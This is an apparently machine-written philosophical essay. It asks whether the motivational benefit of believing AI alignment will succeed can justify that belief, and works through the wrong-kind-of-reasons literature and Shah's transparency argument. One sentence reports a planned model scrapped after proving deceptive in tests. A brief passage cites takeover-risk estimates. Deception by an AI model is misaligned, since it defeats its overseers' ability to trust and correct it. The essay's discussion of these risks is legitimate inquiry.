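# Motivation as a reason to believe that AI alignment is achievable: the wrong-kind-of-reasons problem

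## What is being claimed when someone believes in alignment because it keeps them working

AI alignment is the task of getting AI systems, including systems more capable than people, to pursue what their developers and users intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this for the more capable systems, and some of the people trying find that they work better when they believe it can be done. Philosophers have long asked whether a belief's benefit to the believer can be a reason to hold it. They now discuss this question as part of the "wrong-kind-of-reasons problem", which is the problem of explaining why some considerations in favour of an attitude, such as a belief or a fear, don't seem to be proper grounds for it.

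Informed people disagree widely about how hard alignment is. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he had never been so optimistic about the problem. He added that aligning superhuman systems remains unsolved, and that present work is alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. His colleague Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), judges most current models to be "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about later ones. Hubinger uses Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP (a famous open problem in mathematics), and thinks nobody has yet seen much evidence to rule out Apollo-level difficulty.

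The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and Nate Soares now heads, is far more pessimistic. *The Problem* (MIRI, 2025) says the field is nowhere near being able to give a superintelligent system good goals. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. In August 2026, Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, at a conference. Yudkowsky said he expected the alignment of superhuman systems to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026).

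When the evidence leaves experts this divided, a researcher's temperament or her need to get through the working week can considerably influence what she believes.

### Three readings of "achievable"

"Alignment is achievable" can mean at least three things, and people switch between them. POSSIBLE is the claim that some method would work, whether or not anyone finds it. TRACTABLE is the claim that more work appreciably raises the chance of success. SUCCESS is the claim that people will achieve alignment in time. SUCCESS entails POSSIBLE, because people can't achieve alignment if no method would work. Otherwise, any of these claims can be true while another is false.

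POSSIBLE is the weakest claim, and even the best-known pessimists grant it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues at length that we should expect catastrophe, but he notes that none of his argument is about anything being impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned system if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that actually work. MIRI also expects that safe designs exist in principle and calls them a long-term hope. The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, covers superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", which leaves other techniques open. Someone with these views can accept POSSIBLE without accepting TRACTABLE, because they can believe the textbook could exist and still doubt that a few hundred more researchers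 this decade would change the odds.

People assert POSSIBLE more often than they explain it. A January 2025 forum post, *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*, criticizes researchers for typically making the claim confidently in one sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy. The post adds that if alignment is not solvable, the alignment community is not viable. That may well be true, and it explains why members of the community would like alignment to be solvable, but it is not evidence that alignment is solvable. Not everyone accepts the claim, either. In December 2025, Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, thought that safe, aligned AI was possible. In the autumn of 2026, a week after OpenAI scrapped a planned model that had proved deceptive in tests, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* attributed the view in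 its title to him.

The target is also vague. The essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* concedes that the standard "can be quite hazy" and proposes several conditions. One is that people can get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligent AI from some of the systems in question. A reader who demands perfect obedience from every system in every circumstance will assign success a lower probability than one who adopts the essay's conditions, though the two may agree on all the facts.

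TRACTABLE is a claim about how much the chance of SUCCESS would rise if more work were done. The increase can be large even if the chance remains low. Suppose someone puts the chance at 0.10 with present effort and 0.30 with twice the effort. She has good reason to think the problem is tractable, but she should expect failure either way.

Someone can think that effort matters a great deal without predicting that it will be enough. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, holds roughly this view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety, neither of which is guaranteed. Russell similarly thought in December that companies would not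 make their systems safe enough without regulation. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses, but still calls for immediate action.

Confidence that alignment will succeed can also take away someone's motive for working on it, as it did for Adrià Garriga-Alonso. He left his job in AI safety because, as he told Transformer, there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that the tools researchers already have "will probably suffice", though he wants people to keep doing the obvious things and watching for warning signs. So he expects SUCCESS and doubts that extra work would make it much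 more likely.

Soares is close to the opposite case. According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, he puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50% and has paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade, yet he says he does everything he can to prevent that outcome, which he does not consider inevitable. He now calls for a halt to training general-purpose systems, so his persistence may owe little to any belief about alignment. Together, the two men's cases show that more confidence does not always mean more work. Whether a hopeful belief keeps someone working depends on the person and the belief.

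### Ana, her credence and her belief

Suppose that Ana, an alignment researcher, has a credence (a degree of confidence between 0 and 1) of 0.20 in SUCCESS, based on her evidence. This number is stipulated because it can't be derived from the published estimates, most of which are about something else. MIRI's 90% is the probability of extinction if governments do not act. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Humanity could survive without ever aligning a superintelligence, for instance by not building one.

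Outright belief, unlike credence, is the state a person reports when she says that something is so without giving a number. Philosophers dispute how the two are related. Some hold that believing something is just having a credence in it above some high threshold. Others hold that belief is a separate state, since someone may be 99.9% confident that her lottery ticket will lose and still not believe outright that it will. The dispute hardly matters for Ana, because a credence of 0.20 is far too low to count as belief on any account. If her beliefs fit her evidence, she does not believe that people will align these systems in time.

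But she notices that in the months when she thinks of alignment as something people will achieve, she stays late and starts new projects. When she keeps the 0.20 in mind, she drifts, and twice she has nearly left the field. She concludes that she is much more likely to keep working if she believes alignment is achievable. We can call this the motivational benefit. She could be wrong about it, since experiments that go well may make her both hopeful and industrious, in which case her hope isn't what keeps her working. This section assumes for the sake of argument that she is right about the cause.

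It matters which reading of "achievable" she must believe in order to keep working. If POSSIBLE is enough, she may have no difficulty, since her credence in it logically has to be at least 0.20 and her evidence could support 0.90. TRACTABLE might be just as easy. Suppose she thinks the field is equally likely to stay at its present size or to double, and puts the chance of SUCCESS at 0.15 if it stays the same and 0.25 if it doubles. Her overall credence in SUCCESS is then 0.20, and she can be quite sure that more work helps. If either belief is enough to keep her working, she already has evidence for it. The case to keep in mind is the hard one, in which only a belief in SUCCESS keeps her working. Her evidence then supports a credence of 0.20, and only the benefit of believing could justify a higher one.

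### Reasons, causes and three questions about the benefit

A normative reason counts in favour of an attitude or action, while a mere cause brings the attitude about without supporting it. Garriga-Alonso remarks that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger, because their jobs and sense of importance depend on it. If he is right, this incentive explains some of the pessimism among alignment researchers, but it doesn't give them a reason to be pessimistic, and an honest researcher who noticed its influence on her would want to correct for it. Optimism has similar causes. Ambitious organisations like to hire people who never call a problem insurmountable, and those people then shape the prevailing attitude.

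So nobody needs to deny that the motivational benefit could cause Ana to believe in SUCCESS. People talk themselves into useful beliefs all the time. What is in dispute is whether the benefit has any normative standing, and that divides into three questions:

- Is the benefit a reason for Ana to *believe* that people will achieve alignment in time?
- Is it a reason for her to *bring it about* that she believes this, say by choosing cheerful colleagues or by no longer reading the gloomier forecasts?
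- Is it *evidence* that the belief is true?

The answers can differ. Changing one's reading or one's company is an action, and the good an action would do is an ordinary reason for doing it. One can therefore think that Ana has some reason to work on her own mind and deny that she has any extra reason to believe what she would end up believing. (She may also have reasons against tampering with her judgement, given that her job depends on it.)

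The usefulness of a belief is normally not evidence that it is true. Ana's belief would energize her just as much if the problem had no solution. The exception is a belief that helps to make itself true. If Ana's staying on raises the chance of SUCCESS, then the fact that she will stay on is evidence for SUCCESS. But she is one researcher among many, so the effect on a credence of 0.20 is presumably very small.

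Philosophers divide into two camps over the question about believing. Evidentialism is the view that only evidence, meaning anything that bears on whether the believed proposition is true, can be a normative reason for belief. Such considerations are called evidential reasons. Pragmatism here is the view that some practical considerations, meaning facts about the good or harm that holding the belief would do, are normative reasons for belief as well.

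Evidentialists and pragmatists disagree about whether the benefit of Ana's belief should count at all in deciding what to believe. An evidentialist can still agree that the belief would be good for her to have, and even that she should take steps to acquire it. A pragmatist can agree that evidence nearly always matters more, and that keeping one researcher at work is too small a benefit to justify going from 0.20 to outright belief.

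### How people in the field argue about optimism

People who work on AI risk argue about the uses of optimism, mostly on forums and seldom in these terms. An editor of AI safety research has argued there that anyone who wants to complete an ambitious project gains a great deal by presuming that almost any obstacle can be overcome. The editor also thought this habit had led the field to overestimate its chances of finding a measure that reduces the risk and of carrying it out. The editor's answer was to be optimistic while working but set the optimism aside when deciding where to give money. That division is hard to maintain with a belief. If Ana comes to believe in SUCCESS, she will still hold that belief when she advises a funder or tells a student whether to enter the field. But "presuming" may mean something weaker than believing, such as treating a proposition as true for the purposes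 of a plan.

Other contributors complain that the word "optimism" covers both a temperament and a forecast, although a cheerful person can think catastrophe likely. One of them warned that because cheerfulness is a good trait, people who admire it easily come to think it desirable to *expect* a good outcome, when they should be finding out whether one is likely. This contributor thought the confusion gets worse once "optimist" and "pessimist" become names for rival groups, because an optimist sounds like the better sort of person to be. Another contributor distinguished how probable a good outcome is, how good it would be, and how much "steam" a person has for pursuing it. In those terms, Ana has plenty of steam only when she raises her estimate of the probability, and the complaint is that her need for steam is a bad guide to how probable a good outcome is.

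The wrong-kind-of-reasons complaint doesn't apply to all encouragement. A few years ago, when only about 150 people worked full time on technical AI safety, one essayist tried to raise the morale of discouraged researchers with arguments about the problem itself. Two years before he helped achieve powered flight, Wilbur Wright had thought it was fifty years away, so the essay argued that a researcher's feeling that a solution is remote is weak evidence of when it will come. It added that such a small, young field would have little to show even if its problem were soluble. A critic replied that crowding more people into a field without a clear grasp of its problem tends to produce conformity and work aimed at whatever is easiest to measure. Both were arguing about whether alignment is tractable, so even a reader with no interest in her own morale could weigh what they said. Ana's observation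 that she works harder when she believes in success gives such a reader no comparable evidence about whether alignment is achievable.

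## Right and wrong kinds of reason for an attitude

Ana's difficulty also arises for attitudes other than belief. Suppose someone will pay you to be afraid of a harmless spider. The money seems to give you a reason to be afraid, but it doesn't make the spider dangerous, and danger makes fear fitting. Philosophers call the money a wrong-kind reason, a consideration that favours having an attitude without showing that the attitude is fitting, or correct, for its object. They find the same contrast in admiration, desire, envy and intention, and many hope one account will cover all of these as well as belief.

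### A demon who wants to be admired

The present debate took shape around the fitting-attitude theory of value, which holds that to be valuable is to be a fitting object of some favourable attitude, such as admiration or desire. An admirable person, for instance, is just someone whom it is fitting to admire. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, trace the idea back at least to Franz Brentano in 1889. They think the theory has the considerable advantage of explaining why we should care about valuable things, since it holds that being valuable consists in being something we should care about.

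Many defenders of the theory explain fittingness in terms of reasons. According to T. M. Scanlon, whose 1998 book revived the approach, a thing is valuable if it has other properties that give us reasons to respond to it favourably. Now imagine an evil demon who will punish us severely unless we admire him. His readiness to punish us is a property of his, and it seems to give us a very strong reason to admire him. The theory then implies that he is admirable. But he obviously isn't, and threatening people who fail to admire him makes him worse. (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen adapted the case from Roger Crisp, whose demon insisted on a preference for a saucer of mud.)

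Reasons against an attitude can also be of the wrong kind. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson imagine a rich and generous but touchy friend, who will give you less if he suspects you of envying his possessions. That is a good reason not to envy him, but his possessions may still be just as enviable.

A defender of the theory will want to reply that only right-kind reasons count towards value. But she can't explain the right kind as the reasons given by whatever makes a thing valuable, since value is what she set out to explain. Some philosophers therefore treat fittingness as a basic notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes their view that the demon's threat may give us a reason to admire him, and may even make it true that we ought to, but doesn't make him worthy of admiration. This view gives the right answer about the demon, but it's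 less clear that it explains anything, because people who were unsure what separates the two kinds of reason may be just as unsure what fittingness is.

Lord and Sylvan (2019), in *Reasons*, point out that the same problem arises for properties such as being trustworthy or credible. Suppose a proposition is credible when there is sufficient reason to believe it. If the motivational benefit is a reason for Ana to believe SUCCESS, and a large enough benefit would be a sufficient reason, then SUCCESS could become credible because Ana is easily discouraged. Nobody assessing the prospects of alignment would accept that, so even a pragmatist has to exclude the benefit from her account of credibility.

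### A reward for an intention

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) raises a similar difficulty for intention. Someone offers you a reward for intending to drink a toxin that will make you ill. You get the reward if you form the intention, whether or not you later drink. But you can foresee that when the time comes, you will have a good reason not to drink and nothing to gain by drinking. It is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink the toxin if you know this.

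If the reward were for drinking, there would be no puzzle, because you would weigh the money against the illness and might well decide to drink. *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons* (Schroeder 2012) compares the puzzle with Pascal's argument that we should believe in God because of what we stand to gain. Anyone convinced by Anselm's argument that God exists will believe straight away, but someone convinced by Pascal has to take a longer route to belief, perhaps by going to Mass more often and arguing less with atheist friends. Neither the reward for intending to drink nor the reward for believing in God seems to make the attitude rational as an intention or as a belief.

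### Three marks of the right kind

Philosophers usually use three tests to recognise right-kind reasons. Such a reason bears on whether the attitude is correct, can move us directly to adopt it, and doesn't depend on rewards for having it. The motivational benefit of Ana's belief fails all three tests, though each is more complicated than it looks.

A belief is correct if it is true. As we saw, the usefulness of Ana's belief is no evidence that it is true, apart from whatever small difference her own work makes. Heuer (2018), in *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, objects that good reasons for belief can lead us away from the truth. If your friend's number appears on your phone, you have a right-kind reason to believe that he is calling, even if a thief has his phone. We can accommodate this case by saying that a right-kind reason must be some indication of truth, even if it sometimes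 misleads. The number on the phone then counts as a right-kind reason, but the benefit of Ana's belief still does not. Heuer's other objection is harder to answer, because intentions have no agreed standard of correctness comparable to truth, so a test based on correctness may be of little use in the toxin puzzle.

To illustrate how a reason can move us directly, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of a cat that comes in soaking wet, from which its owner infers that it is raining. They contrast this with believing that a serious problem in our lives has a solution. The belief may make life more bearable, but we can't infer from this that there is a solution. Similarly, Ana can't reason, "I work better when I believe that we will succeed, so we will succeed."

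Heuer suggests asking whether we can reason from the consideration to the attitude. The test shouldn't depend on how easy the belief is to form because, as she notes, it can be very hard to believe that your best friend has committed a terrible crime, however good the evidence. Ana's benefit fails this version of the test too. It could cause her belief through several months of wishful thinking without her ever using it as a premise.

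Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen proposed a version of this test for admiration, in which a right-kind reason must both justify the attitude and be what we admire the person *for*. A brave woman's courage meets both conditions, whereas someone who tries to admire the demon will presumably have to find something else to admire about him. But Folke Tersman suggested a more demanding demon, who wants people to admire him precisely for his determination to punish them if they don't. Stephen Darwall doubts that anyone could do this. If anyone could, the threat would meet both conditions and the demon would still be despicable. So being able to adopt an attitude on a certain ground doesn't guarantee that the ground is of the right kind.

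The remaining mark of the right kind of reason is that it doesn't depend on the rewards of holding the attitude. Suppose a team shows that an alignment method keeps working on much larger models. This result supports SUCCESS whether or not believing SUCCESS would benefit Ana. The motivational benefit, by contrast, lies entirely in how the belief would help her work, so it would disappear if the belief stopped energizing her.

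Some wrong-kind reasons don't involve rewards, however. Parents may have a duty to cherish their children even if the children are unworthy and no good comes of it. Similarly, Ana might feel that she owes it to her colleagues to believe in their common project. She would gain nothing from this duty, but it would be no better a ground for predicting success than the belief's effect on her working hours. Dependence on rewards is therefore a good sign that a reason is of the wrong kind, but it can't define the wrong kind.

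### Object-given and state-given reasons

One natural explanation of the marks is that right-kind reasons concern what an attitude is about, while wrong-kind reasons concern the attitude itself. In 2001, Derek Parfit drew a distinction of this sort for desires, calling a reason to want something *object-given* if it comes from facts about the thing wanted and *state-given* if it comes from facts about having the desire. Christian Piller similarly distinguished reasons related to an attitude's content from reasons related to the attitude. This distinction also seems to give the right results for belief. Evidence about alignment methods concerns SUCCESS, and the motivational benefit concerns Ana's state of believing in it.

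The trouble is that the same fact can be about both the attitude and its object. If believing in SUCCESS would keep Ana working, then SUCCESS has the property of being a proposition that would keep her working if she believed it. This turns a fact about the belief into a fact about its object, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen show that we can do the same with any property of any attitude. Excluding such properties as artificial, so that only an object's genuine properties can give object-given reasons, may deal with SUCCESS and with the saucer of mud. It doesn't deal with the demon who demands admiration for himself, because his readiness to punish us is a genuine property of the object of our admiration, yet it gives us the wrong kind of reason to admire him.

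Schroeder adds that different attitudes can have the same object. On one common view, the belief that you will go to the beach and the intention to go both have the same object, the proposition that you will go. Evidence that you will go bears on that proposition, but it is a reason to believe you will go, not to intend to go. Likewise, Ana's record of nearly leaving the field is evidence that she will leave, but it would be strange for her to treat it as a reason to *intend* to leave. A right-kind reason has to bear on the object in a way that suits the particular attitude, and we can't tell which way that is just by distinguishing objects from states.

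### Reasons to stay undecided

The cases so far involve object-given reasons that seem to be of the wrong kind. Schroeder also argues that some state-given reasons are of the right kind. He imagines wondering whether to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow. The drive will be worth the traffic only if his brother is there, and his brother will ring this afternoon to say whether he will be. Given what he knows now, he should stay at home, but since the call will come before he has to leave, it makes sense not to decide yet. The expected call is a state-given reason because it bears on whether to have made up his mind and doesn't make the drive any better or worse. Yet he can easily stay undecided because of it, and he is rational to do so.

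In his example about belief, his doctor has several times found a suspicious spot on his skin, and each time it has turned out to be harmless. Now the doctor has found another, and a sample has gone to the laboratory. His past results suggest that this spot is harmless too, but it is sensible to wait for the report before concluding that it is. The fact that a report is coming isn't evidence either way. By contrast, if someone offered us $1,000 to remain undecided about a question on which all the evidence was already in, most of us would find it hard to suspend judgement for that reason, although we could try to distract ourselves.

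In *State-Given Reasons*, Schroeder regards the general argument behind these examples as more important than any one of them. A proposition is either true or false, but a person can believe it, disbelieve it or remain undecided. If only evidence for and against the proposition counted, anything that counted against believing it would also count in favour of disbelieving it. But when the evidence only slightly favours a proposition, it is usually irrational to believe it, so something seems to count against belief without supporting disbelief. One could answer that no further reason is needed, because slight evidence isn't enough for belief. That answer works less well for the skin test, where the existing evidence might have been enough if no report had been on its way.

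Critics have tried to explain the examples differently. Graham Hubbs (2013), in *How Reasons Bear on Intentions*, used G. E. M. Anscombe's account of practical reasoning to argue that Schroeder's central argument about intention fails. Nishi Shah and Matthew Silverstein held that Schroeder had confused reasons for being undecided with reasons not to deliberate. Schroeder conceded one example to them. He had imagined putting off a choice between two graduate schools because his smoke alarm was going off, and had counted the alarm as a right-kind reason to have no intention yet. But if he had already chosen a school, the alarm would have been an equally good reason not to reconsider his choice just then, so it is only a reason to think about something else.

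News of the brother's call, by contrast, would give Schroeder a reason to reopen the question if he had already decided to stay at home. He might be 90% sure that his brother will be in Los Angeles and still think the remaining risk makes the drive not worth it. He would then intend to stay at home while expecting, with 90% confidence, that he would soon be rationally required to change his mind. That does seem to be a fault in the intention itself, whether or not he has time to deliberate.

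It is less clear that the argument applies to belief. If he is 95% confident that the spot is harmless and the test is decisive, he thinks there is only a 5% chance that the report will change his mind, so he can't expect it to. If believing early is a mistake, it must be for some other reason, and Schroeder admits that the belief cases are more controversial.

Schroeder's examples don't help Ana, even if he is right about them, because they involve state-given reasons *not* to believe. He suspects that the only right-kind reasons in favour of a belief are evidence that it is true, because one can always remain undecided and act in ignorance. He also thinks that the bad consequences of a mistake can count against a belief. For example, if you will lose your house unless you deposit a cheque by Sunday, you need better evidence than usual before you believe that the bank will be open on Saturday.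 In Ana's case, people who wrongly expect SUCCESS may neglect other precautions. On Schroeder's view, this danger could raise the amount of evidence she needs, but the motivational benefit of believing couldn't count as any of that evidence.

### What a solution has to explain

Any solution has to explain why the marks of right-kind reasons occur together. In *Reasons Wrong and Right*, Sharadin (2016) asks for a single explanation of why attitudes are generally easier to form for right-kind reasons and why these reasons have a special bearing on whether an attitude is rational. Schroeder's examples suggest that the explanation must also cover reasons for having no attitude. A fitting-attitude theorist needs an explanation that doesn't rely on the notion of value.

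Attitudes have standards of correctness, but so do many activities, so this fact alone doesn't solve the wrong-kind-of-reasons problem. Lord and Sylvan describe a Boy Scout who is practising a half hitch when a rival offers him $20 to tie it wrongly. The money is the wrong kind of reason by the standards of knot-tying, but he readily ties the knot wrongly to get it. Belief and intention respond less readily to bribes, and a solution should explain why. Pamela Hieronymi tries to explain this by appealing to the question a person settles in forming an attitude.

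Heuer doubts that the wrong-kind-of-reasons problem is a single problem. If a friend who understands medical research tells you that a researcher's work is brilliant, you can reasonably come to admire the researcher on that basis, so the testimony has some features of a right-kind reason. But the testimony isn't part of what makes her admirable, so a fitting-attitude theorist must exclude it. If Heuer is right, an account that solves the problem for the theory of value may tell us little about belief. The verdict on Ana would not change, because her benefit fails every test we have for belief.

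A reason of the wrong kind may still be strong, although "wrong" sounds like a criticism. Sharadin compares two reasons for believing that a concert begins at eight. One is a dim memory that last year's did, and the other is that criminals will torture your family unless you believe it. The memory is a weak reason of the right kind, while the threat is of the wrong kind but seems far stronger. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also think that a wrong-kind reason can be compelling and can outweigh right-kind ones. Others say that such considerations are only reasons to want the attitude or to bring it about, but they too must explain how to tell these from reasons for the attitude itself.

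A consideration can also be a right-kind reason without being a normative reason. Lord and Sylvan observe that a butler has a right-kind reason, by the standards of table-setting, to put the forks to the left of the knives, even though it may not matter where the forks go. So when an evidentialist shows that the motivational benefit is a wrong-kind reason for Ana's belief, he has shown that it doesn't make SUCCESS any more credible, and a pragmatist can agree. To conclude that the benefit is no reason for her to believe, he needs a further premise, for instance that something can be a reason for a belief only if the believer could reason from it to that belief.

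## Shah's argument from transparency

In *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, Shah (2006) defends this premise, which he calls the deliberative constraint. He combines it with an observation about how people make up their minds, and concludes that only evidence can be a reason for belief. If he is right, the motivational benefit is not a reason for Ana to believe SUCCESS.

### What happens when Ana asks whether to believe

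Suppose Ana is deciding whether to believe SUCCESS. She thinks about whether a method that worked on small models will work on larger ones, and how many years the field has before companies build systems that nobody can check. She knows that she works longer hours when she is hopeful, but this doesn't help her answer the question. If she keeps thinking about her hours anyway, she soon finds herself asking instead whether it would be good for her to believe SUCCESS.

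Following Richard Moran, Shah calls this feature of our thinking transparency. The question whether to believe something "inevitably gives way to the factual question" whether it is true, because the answer to the factual question settles what to believe. When we wonder whether to believe that it is snowing, we look out of the window without first having to work out that checking the weather is a good way to decide what to believe.

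People can suppose or imagine something for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Ana can suppose for an afternoon that alignment will succeed because her team wants to plan for that case, and she can picture the celebrations because it cheers her up. Wald (2015), in *Transparency and Reasons for Belief*, contrasts this with belief using the example of someone who can imagine that he has won an award because imagining it makes him happy, but can't believe it for that reason.

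Transparency only limits what we can consciously treat as settling the question. Shah accepts that wishful thinking often influences belief, and Wald cites psychological studies of how it does so. In these studies, people with an incentive to reach a particular conclusion were more likely to reach it. They did so by looking longer at the evidence for it and searching their memories longer for supporting examples, presumably without noticing. In her hopeful months, Ana may similarly spend longer on encouraging results. Her wish to keep working would then affect her beliefs only through how she handles the evidence.

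Shah starts from transparency because some pragmatists accept it too. Richard Foley thinks that whether something is a reason for a belief depends only on how it serves the believer's ends. On this view, a man whose wife is having an affair could be irrational to believe that she is, if he would be better off believing her faithful. Yet Foley grants that offering you a million dollars to believe the earth is flat won't persuade you that it is. He takes this to show only that people are bad at responding to some of the reasons they have. Moran infers directly from transparency that all reasons for belief are evidential. Shah agrees with this conclusion but thinks it needs more argument.

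### From deliberation to reasons

Applied to Ana, the argument runs as follows:

1. Something is a reason for Ana to believe SUCCESS only if it could be a reason *for which* she believes it.
2. Something could be a reason for which she believes SUCCESS only if it could move her towards believing it in the way that premises characteristically move people in doxastic deliberation (reasoning that aims to settle whether to believe something).
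3. So something is a reason for her to believe SUCCESS only if it could move her in that way. This is the deliberative constraint, applied to belief.
4. Because of transparency, only considerations that bear on whether SUCCESS is true could move her in that way.
5. The motivational benefit does not bear on whether SUCCESS is true. (This ignores the very small difference that her own work makes.)
6. So the motivational benefit is not a reason for her to believe SUCCESS.

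Shah supports the constraint by appealing to the role of reasons in giving advice. Telling someone he has a reason to repay a loan is advising him, and the advice fails if he could never repay the loan for that reason. We can say that something would be wonderful without advising anyone to do it. It would be wonderful if he jumped over the moon, for example, but it makes no sense to tell him he has a reason to. On Shah's view, we can likewise tell Ana that it would be wonderful if she believed SUCCESS, but not that this gives her a reason to believe it.

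An experiment Ana hasn't heard of can still satisfy the constraint, because a reason doesn't have to have entered her thinking. So can one she dismisses because of a passing bad mood, since the "could" in the constraint means only that no *unalterable* feature of her psychology stands in the way. Shah assumes that transparency is an unalterable feature, at least in everyone likely to read his paper.

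Since the argument is valid, a pragmatist who accepts transparency has to reject the deliberative constraint. Yamada, in *A New Argument for Evidentialism?*, thinks the natural claim to reject is that a reason must be one for which the person could believe. Shah takes the general form of this claim from Bernard Williams, and it is controversial even for actions. Externalists about reasons reject it, and can allow that a person has a reason to do something he couldn't do for that reason. A pragmatist could likewise say that Ana has a reason to believe SUCCESS but can't believe it for that reason.

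Shah expects this move and poses a dilemma for the pragmatist. If she accepts the deliberative constraint, she has to give up pragmatism. If she rejects it, he argues, she also has to deny transparency, because the best explanation of transparency entails the constraint.

### Truth as belief's standard of correctness

Shah's explanation is that the concept of belief includes a standard of correctness: a belief is correct if and only if it is true. He had defended this idea in 2003, and again in 2005 with David Velleman. He also takes deliberation to be reasoning that aims at a result that meets the norms for results of that kind. So when Ana deliberates about whether to *believe* SUCCESS, she already accepts that her belief would be correct only if SUCCESS were true, and she therefore considers only whether it is true. Supposing and imagining have no such standard, so she can do either for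 any purpose.

Shah gets from here to the deliberative constraint by saying that reasons for a belief are considerations that indicate whether the belief would be correct. People explicitly apply the standard of correctness when they deliberate, so anything that can't serve as a premise in deliberation can't be a reason. This also answers the suspicion that he has derived a norm from a psychological fact. On his account, the truth standard explains both why we can't believe for the sake of a reward and why a reward is no reason for belief, so the first fact doesn't explain the second.

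If transparency comes from the concept of belief, as Shah argues, evidentialism holds for anyone who can ask whether to believe something. If transparency were instead an accident of human psychology, creatures with different minds might have practical reasons for belief, just as a few people have a reason to try out for a professional basketball team even though Shah, who lacks the physical ability, does not.

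Shah considers two explanations that a pragmatist might prefer for why we consider only the truth when deciding what to believe. One is that we care about having true beliefs. Ana would then think about research results because she wants to be right about alignment. But she also wants to stay in her job, and if she wanted that more, she should think about her working hours instead. She doesn't, however much she wants to stay. The explanation therefore works only if everyone wants true beliefs more than anything else, which is false. Everyone can understand a husband who would rather go on believing his wife faithful than learn the truth, and some people would sympathise with him.

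The other explanation is a psychological law that only evidence causes human beliefs. Ana would then look for evidence because nothing else would leave her with a belief. Shah replies that this makes transparency an inference ("I'll end up believing it only if I find that it's true, so I had better find out"), and we don't seem to make one. The pragmatist might say that we make the inference too quickly to notice. But the law is false anyway, as wishful thinking shows. If it were true, we could never sensibly accuse anyone of believing something out of prejudice. A pragmatist could limit the law to conscious deliberation, but Shah objects that this would only state transparency as a brute fact, not explain it.

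### Are there exceptions to transparency?

Shah's explanation of transparency can be right only if transparency is real. Piller (2016), in *Evidentialism, Transparency, and Commitments*, agrees with Shah that there are no practical reasons for belief, but thinks that transparency is much more limited than Shah supposes. He points out that the questions "Do I believe this?" and "Should I believe this?" don't always turn into questions about the world. For example, to find out whether you are vain, meaning whether you think too highly of your looks and abilities, you have to watch how you behave rather than study your looks.

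Piller also describes a loyal football fan whose team needs several goals with two minutes left. The fan admits that he would be justified in believing that his team won't win, but he doesn't yet believe it. And when a stranger in an unfamiliar city tells you that the station is to the left, you can't start by considering where the station is, since you have no idea. You have to ask whether you should believe the stranger, and you use your answer to settle where the station is. According to Piller, transparency arises only when a question about belief is an invitation to make up one's mind, and even then, as in the case of the stranger, our attention doesn't always go straight to the world.

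These cases count against Shah's claim that one question always gives way to the other, but only the fan's case helps a pragmatist. The stranger's reliability is evidence about the station. Similarly, if Ana has to ask whether to trust a colleague's report on a method outside her field, she is still looking for evidence about the method.

McHugh (2015), in *The Illusion of Exclusivity*, separates transparency from exclusivity, the weaker claim that we can't respond directly to non-evidential considerations by forming or withholding a belief. Exclusivity implies nothing about how deliberation feels, and it allows that benefits can strike us as relevant to what to believe. Exclusivity would be enough for Shah's fourth step, so Shah could concede the vanity and station cases and keep his argument. But McHugh rejects exclusivity too, and the case of the fan might seem to support him, since the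 fan appears to withhold a belief out of loyalty.

Piller explains such cases by saying that our commitments affect how much evidence we require, while only evidence gives us reasons. If your doctor recommends a treatment with serious side effects, you may want a second opinion before you accept the diagnosis. The same tests have convinced the doctor, but you have more to lose. Ana's devotion to her work could likewise make her slow to conclude that alignment will fail. But in the hard case she would have to believe that it will *succeed*, on evidence that makes failure four times as likely as success, and no sensible standard of evidence is that low.

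Ho (2021), in *Evidentialists' Internalist Argument for Pragmatism*, objects to transparency on the linguistic grounds that questions of the form "whether to do something" usually mean "whether one should do it". If Ana is asking whether she *should* believe SUCCESS, Ho argues, the benefits of believing it can help to answer her question. In Ho's example, David needs an operation that has a 20% chance of success and will kill him if it fails. He might judge that he should believe it will succeed, because the belief would make him braver and less distressed. Ho concedes that David probably can't form the belief for this reason alone, but thinks that a reason only has to be able to lead us to a judgement about what we should believe, not to the belief itself.

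On this reading, the constraint no longer excludes the motivational benefit. An evidentialist will say that David has judged that he should *get himself* to believe that the operation will succeed, which is a conclusion about what to do. Ho replies with the example of a NASA engineer calculating how to bring a spacecraft home. Only data and mathematics can enter her calculation, yet the astronauts' lives are a reason for her to get the correct answer. That is true, but their lives are a reason to get the correct answer *whatever it is*, and don't favour one trajectory over another. The motivational benefit favours one answer to Ana's question, so the comparison doesn't show that the benefit is a reason for her belief.

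### Does the deliberative constraint exclude too much?

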